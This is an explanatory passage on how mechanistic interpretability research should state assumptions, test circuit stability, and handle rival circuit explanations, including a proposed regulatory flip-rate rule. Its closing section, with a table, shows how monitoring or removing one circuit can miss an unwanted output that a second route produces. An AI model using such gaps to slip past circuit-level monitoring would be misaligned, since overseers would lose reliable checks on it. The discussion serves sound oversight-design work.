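Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a rule from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions under which their data would reveal it. They want interpretability papers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to single out this explanation.
3. List the assumptions behind it.
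4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For interventions on activations, one of these assumptions is that the intervention does not activate dormant pathways. The swap study in the invented abstract could therefore add: "We assume that our swaps act through pathways that are active in normal runs. If they do not, this direction still controls the answer but may not carry the variable."

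Lin and Liu also examined ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. In a second audit, two people rated 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which weakens the result. The raters also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu attribute this to unclear papers, but an unclear rating scheme could have the same effect. They chose the ten papers deliberately and don't claim that the counts represent the field.

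Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds tests that an explanation can fail. Researchers should first show that their method recovers a known mechanism, such as an algorithm that the program Tracr has compiled into a transformer. They should also repeat the analysis with randomized weights or labels and reject the explanation if it still holds. The flexible alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models would fail this test. Under the proposal, researchers would also report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in enough detail for an auditor to recompute the results.

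In their 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues recommend that every report of a circuit include its stability. They suggest reporting the average overlap between circuits found on resampled data and how much the circuits' error varies. A study should also state what it resampled. Rephrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the bootstrap datasets, although the higher figure leaves out one of the three tasks. Reporting only the 0.80 would give too favorable a picture of the circuits' stability.

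They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. When they disrupted GPT-2's inputs with random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at one intermediate noise level. If a mechanism appears only under particular settings, researchers should say so in the report.

A stable result may not be unique. In network B, a search that always checks h1 first will return {h1} on every resampled dataset, although {h2} and {h3} pass the same test. A study therefore has to report its search for other circuits that pass separately from the stability of its result.

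Mahale proposes a stricter rule for explanations that companies file with regulators. The filer lists every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with each one, and uses fixed code to turn each resulting circuit into a standard statement. The explanation passes if a large enough share of the settings produce the same statement.

Mahale also measures how often two randomly chosen settings lead to different statements. If N settings produce statements and n of them give a particular one, this flip rate is

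1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose an analysis locates a behavior in early layers under six of ten settings and in late layers under the other four. The most common statement has a share of 60%, and the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

For the IOI task in GPT-2, the most common statement had a share of 41.1%, below the 80% that even the most lenient version of the rule required. The flip rate was 73.2% overall and 59.4% between settings with the same performance measure. Mahale adds that the circuits are not meaningless, since statements from circuits of the same size differed in 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits.

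The rule has two weaknesses. The filer writes the list of settings and can raise the share by leaving some out. Mahale requires a published source for each listed setting, but this doesn't prevent omissions. The rule also gives settings that produce poor circuits the same weight as those that produce accurate ones, and some of the IOI circuits were hardly better than guessing. Requiring a minimum accuracy would address the second weakness.

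### The dispute over whether uniqueness matters

One side of this dispute judges an explanation by its usefulness. It sees no loss in accepting two circuits that predict a model's behavior equally well and give the same control over it. Méloux and colleagues consider the argument over dormant directions resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation, but whether a model uses a direction in normal runs does not depend on anyone's goals.

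The other side holds that understanding requires more than prediction and control. Someone who can interpret the same unit of an XOR network as either OR or AND still doesn't know which of the two the unit computes, or whether it computes either.

Philosophers who favor explanatory pluralism reply that several explanations of one thing can coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out this reply by comparing rival explanations of the same behavior at the same level of detail. They also note that people prefer a single coherent explanation, but this preference isn't evidence that one exists. Physicists work without one in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

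Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between competing explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node. They see more promise in stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. But they suggest that uniqueness may be unattainable if it depends on unrealistic assumptions.

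Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic view for a different reason. An explanation that allows control on the current test set may fail on new inputs, and they cite circuits that proved brittle in this way. They argue that a causal account can specify when an explanation should also work on new inputs. A pragmatist could answer that we should test the explanation under the new conditions too, but we can do that only if we can anticipate them.

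### When rivals change the conclusion

Whether a rival circuit matters in practice depends on what the explanation is for and how the rival circuits are related. Suppose a model can produce an unwanted output by either of two routes, and we know about only one of them.

| How the routes are related | If we monitor route 1 | If we remove route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are active every time, and either is enough | We miss nothing | The output still occurs every time |
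| Route 1 produces the output in 70% of cases and route 2 in the other 30% | We miss 30% of cases | 30% of cases remain |
| Route 2 activates only when route 1 fails | We miss nothing while route 1 works | The output still occurs every time |

If two copies of a circuit are always active together, monitoring one is enough, but removing one leaves the other to produce the behavior. If different circuits handle different inputs, monitoring or removing only one misses the inputs that the others handle. An engineer who plans to monitor a circuit should therefore collect cases of the unwanted output and count how often the circuit was inactive. An engineer who plans to remove it should disable it and check whether the behavior persists on varied inputs. Neither test requires proof that the circuit is unique, and knowing that another circuit exists does not predict the result. When Chen and colleagues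 removed one of their IOI circuits from GPT-2, the model failed the task even though most of the other circuit remained.

An audit is different because the document may state where the behavior is located. A regulator who received the two most common statements in Mahale's study, one placing the behavior in early layers and the other in late layers, would have two incompatible answers. The filer could still report which circuits passed which test, or include only findings that all of those circuits support.

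Rival circuits don't matter to someone who only wants to change a model's answer. In some of the models that Yavuz tested, either of two separate sets of neurons could do this. Rival circuits also don't matter to a claim that something is possible. To show that 14 attention heads are enough for two-digit addition under a given ablation, a researcher needs only one such circuit.
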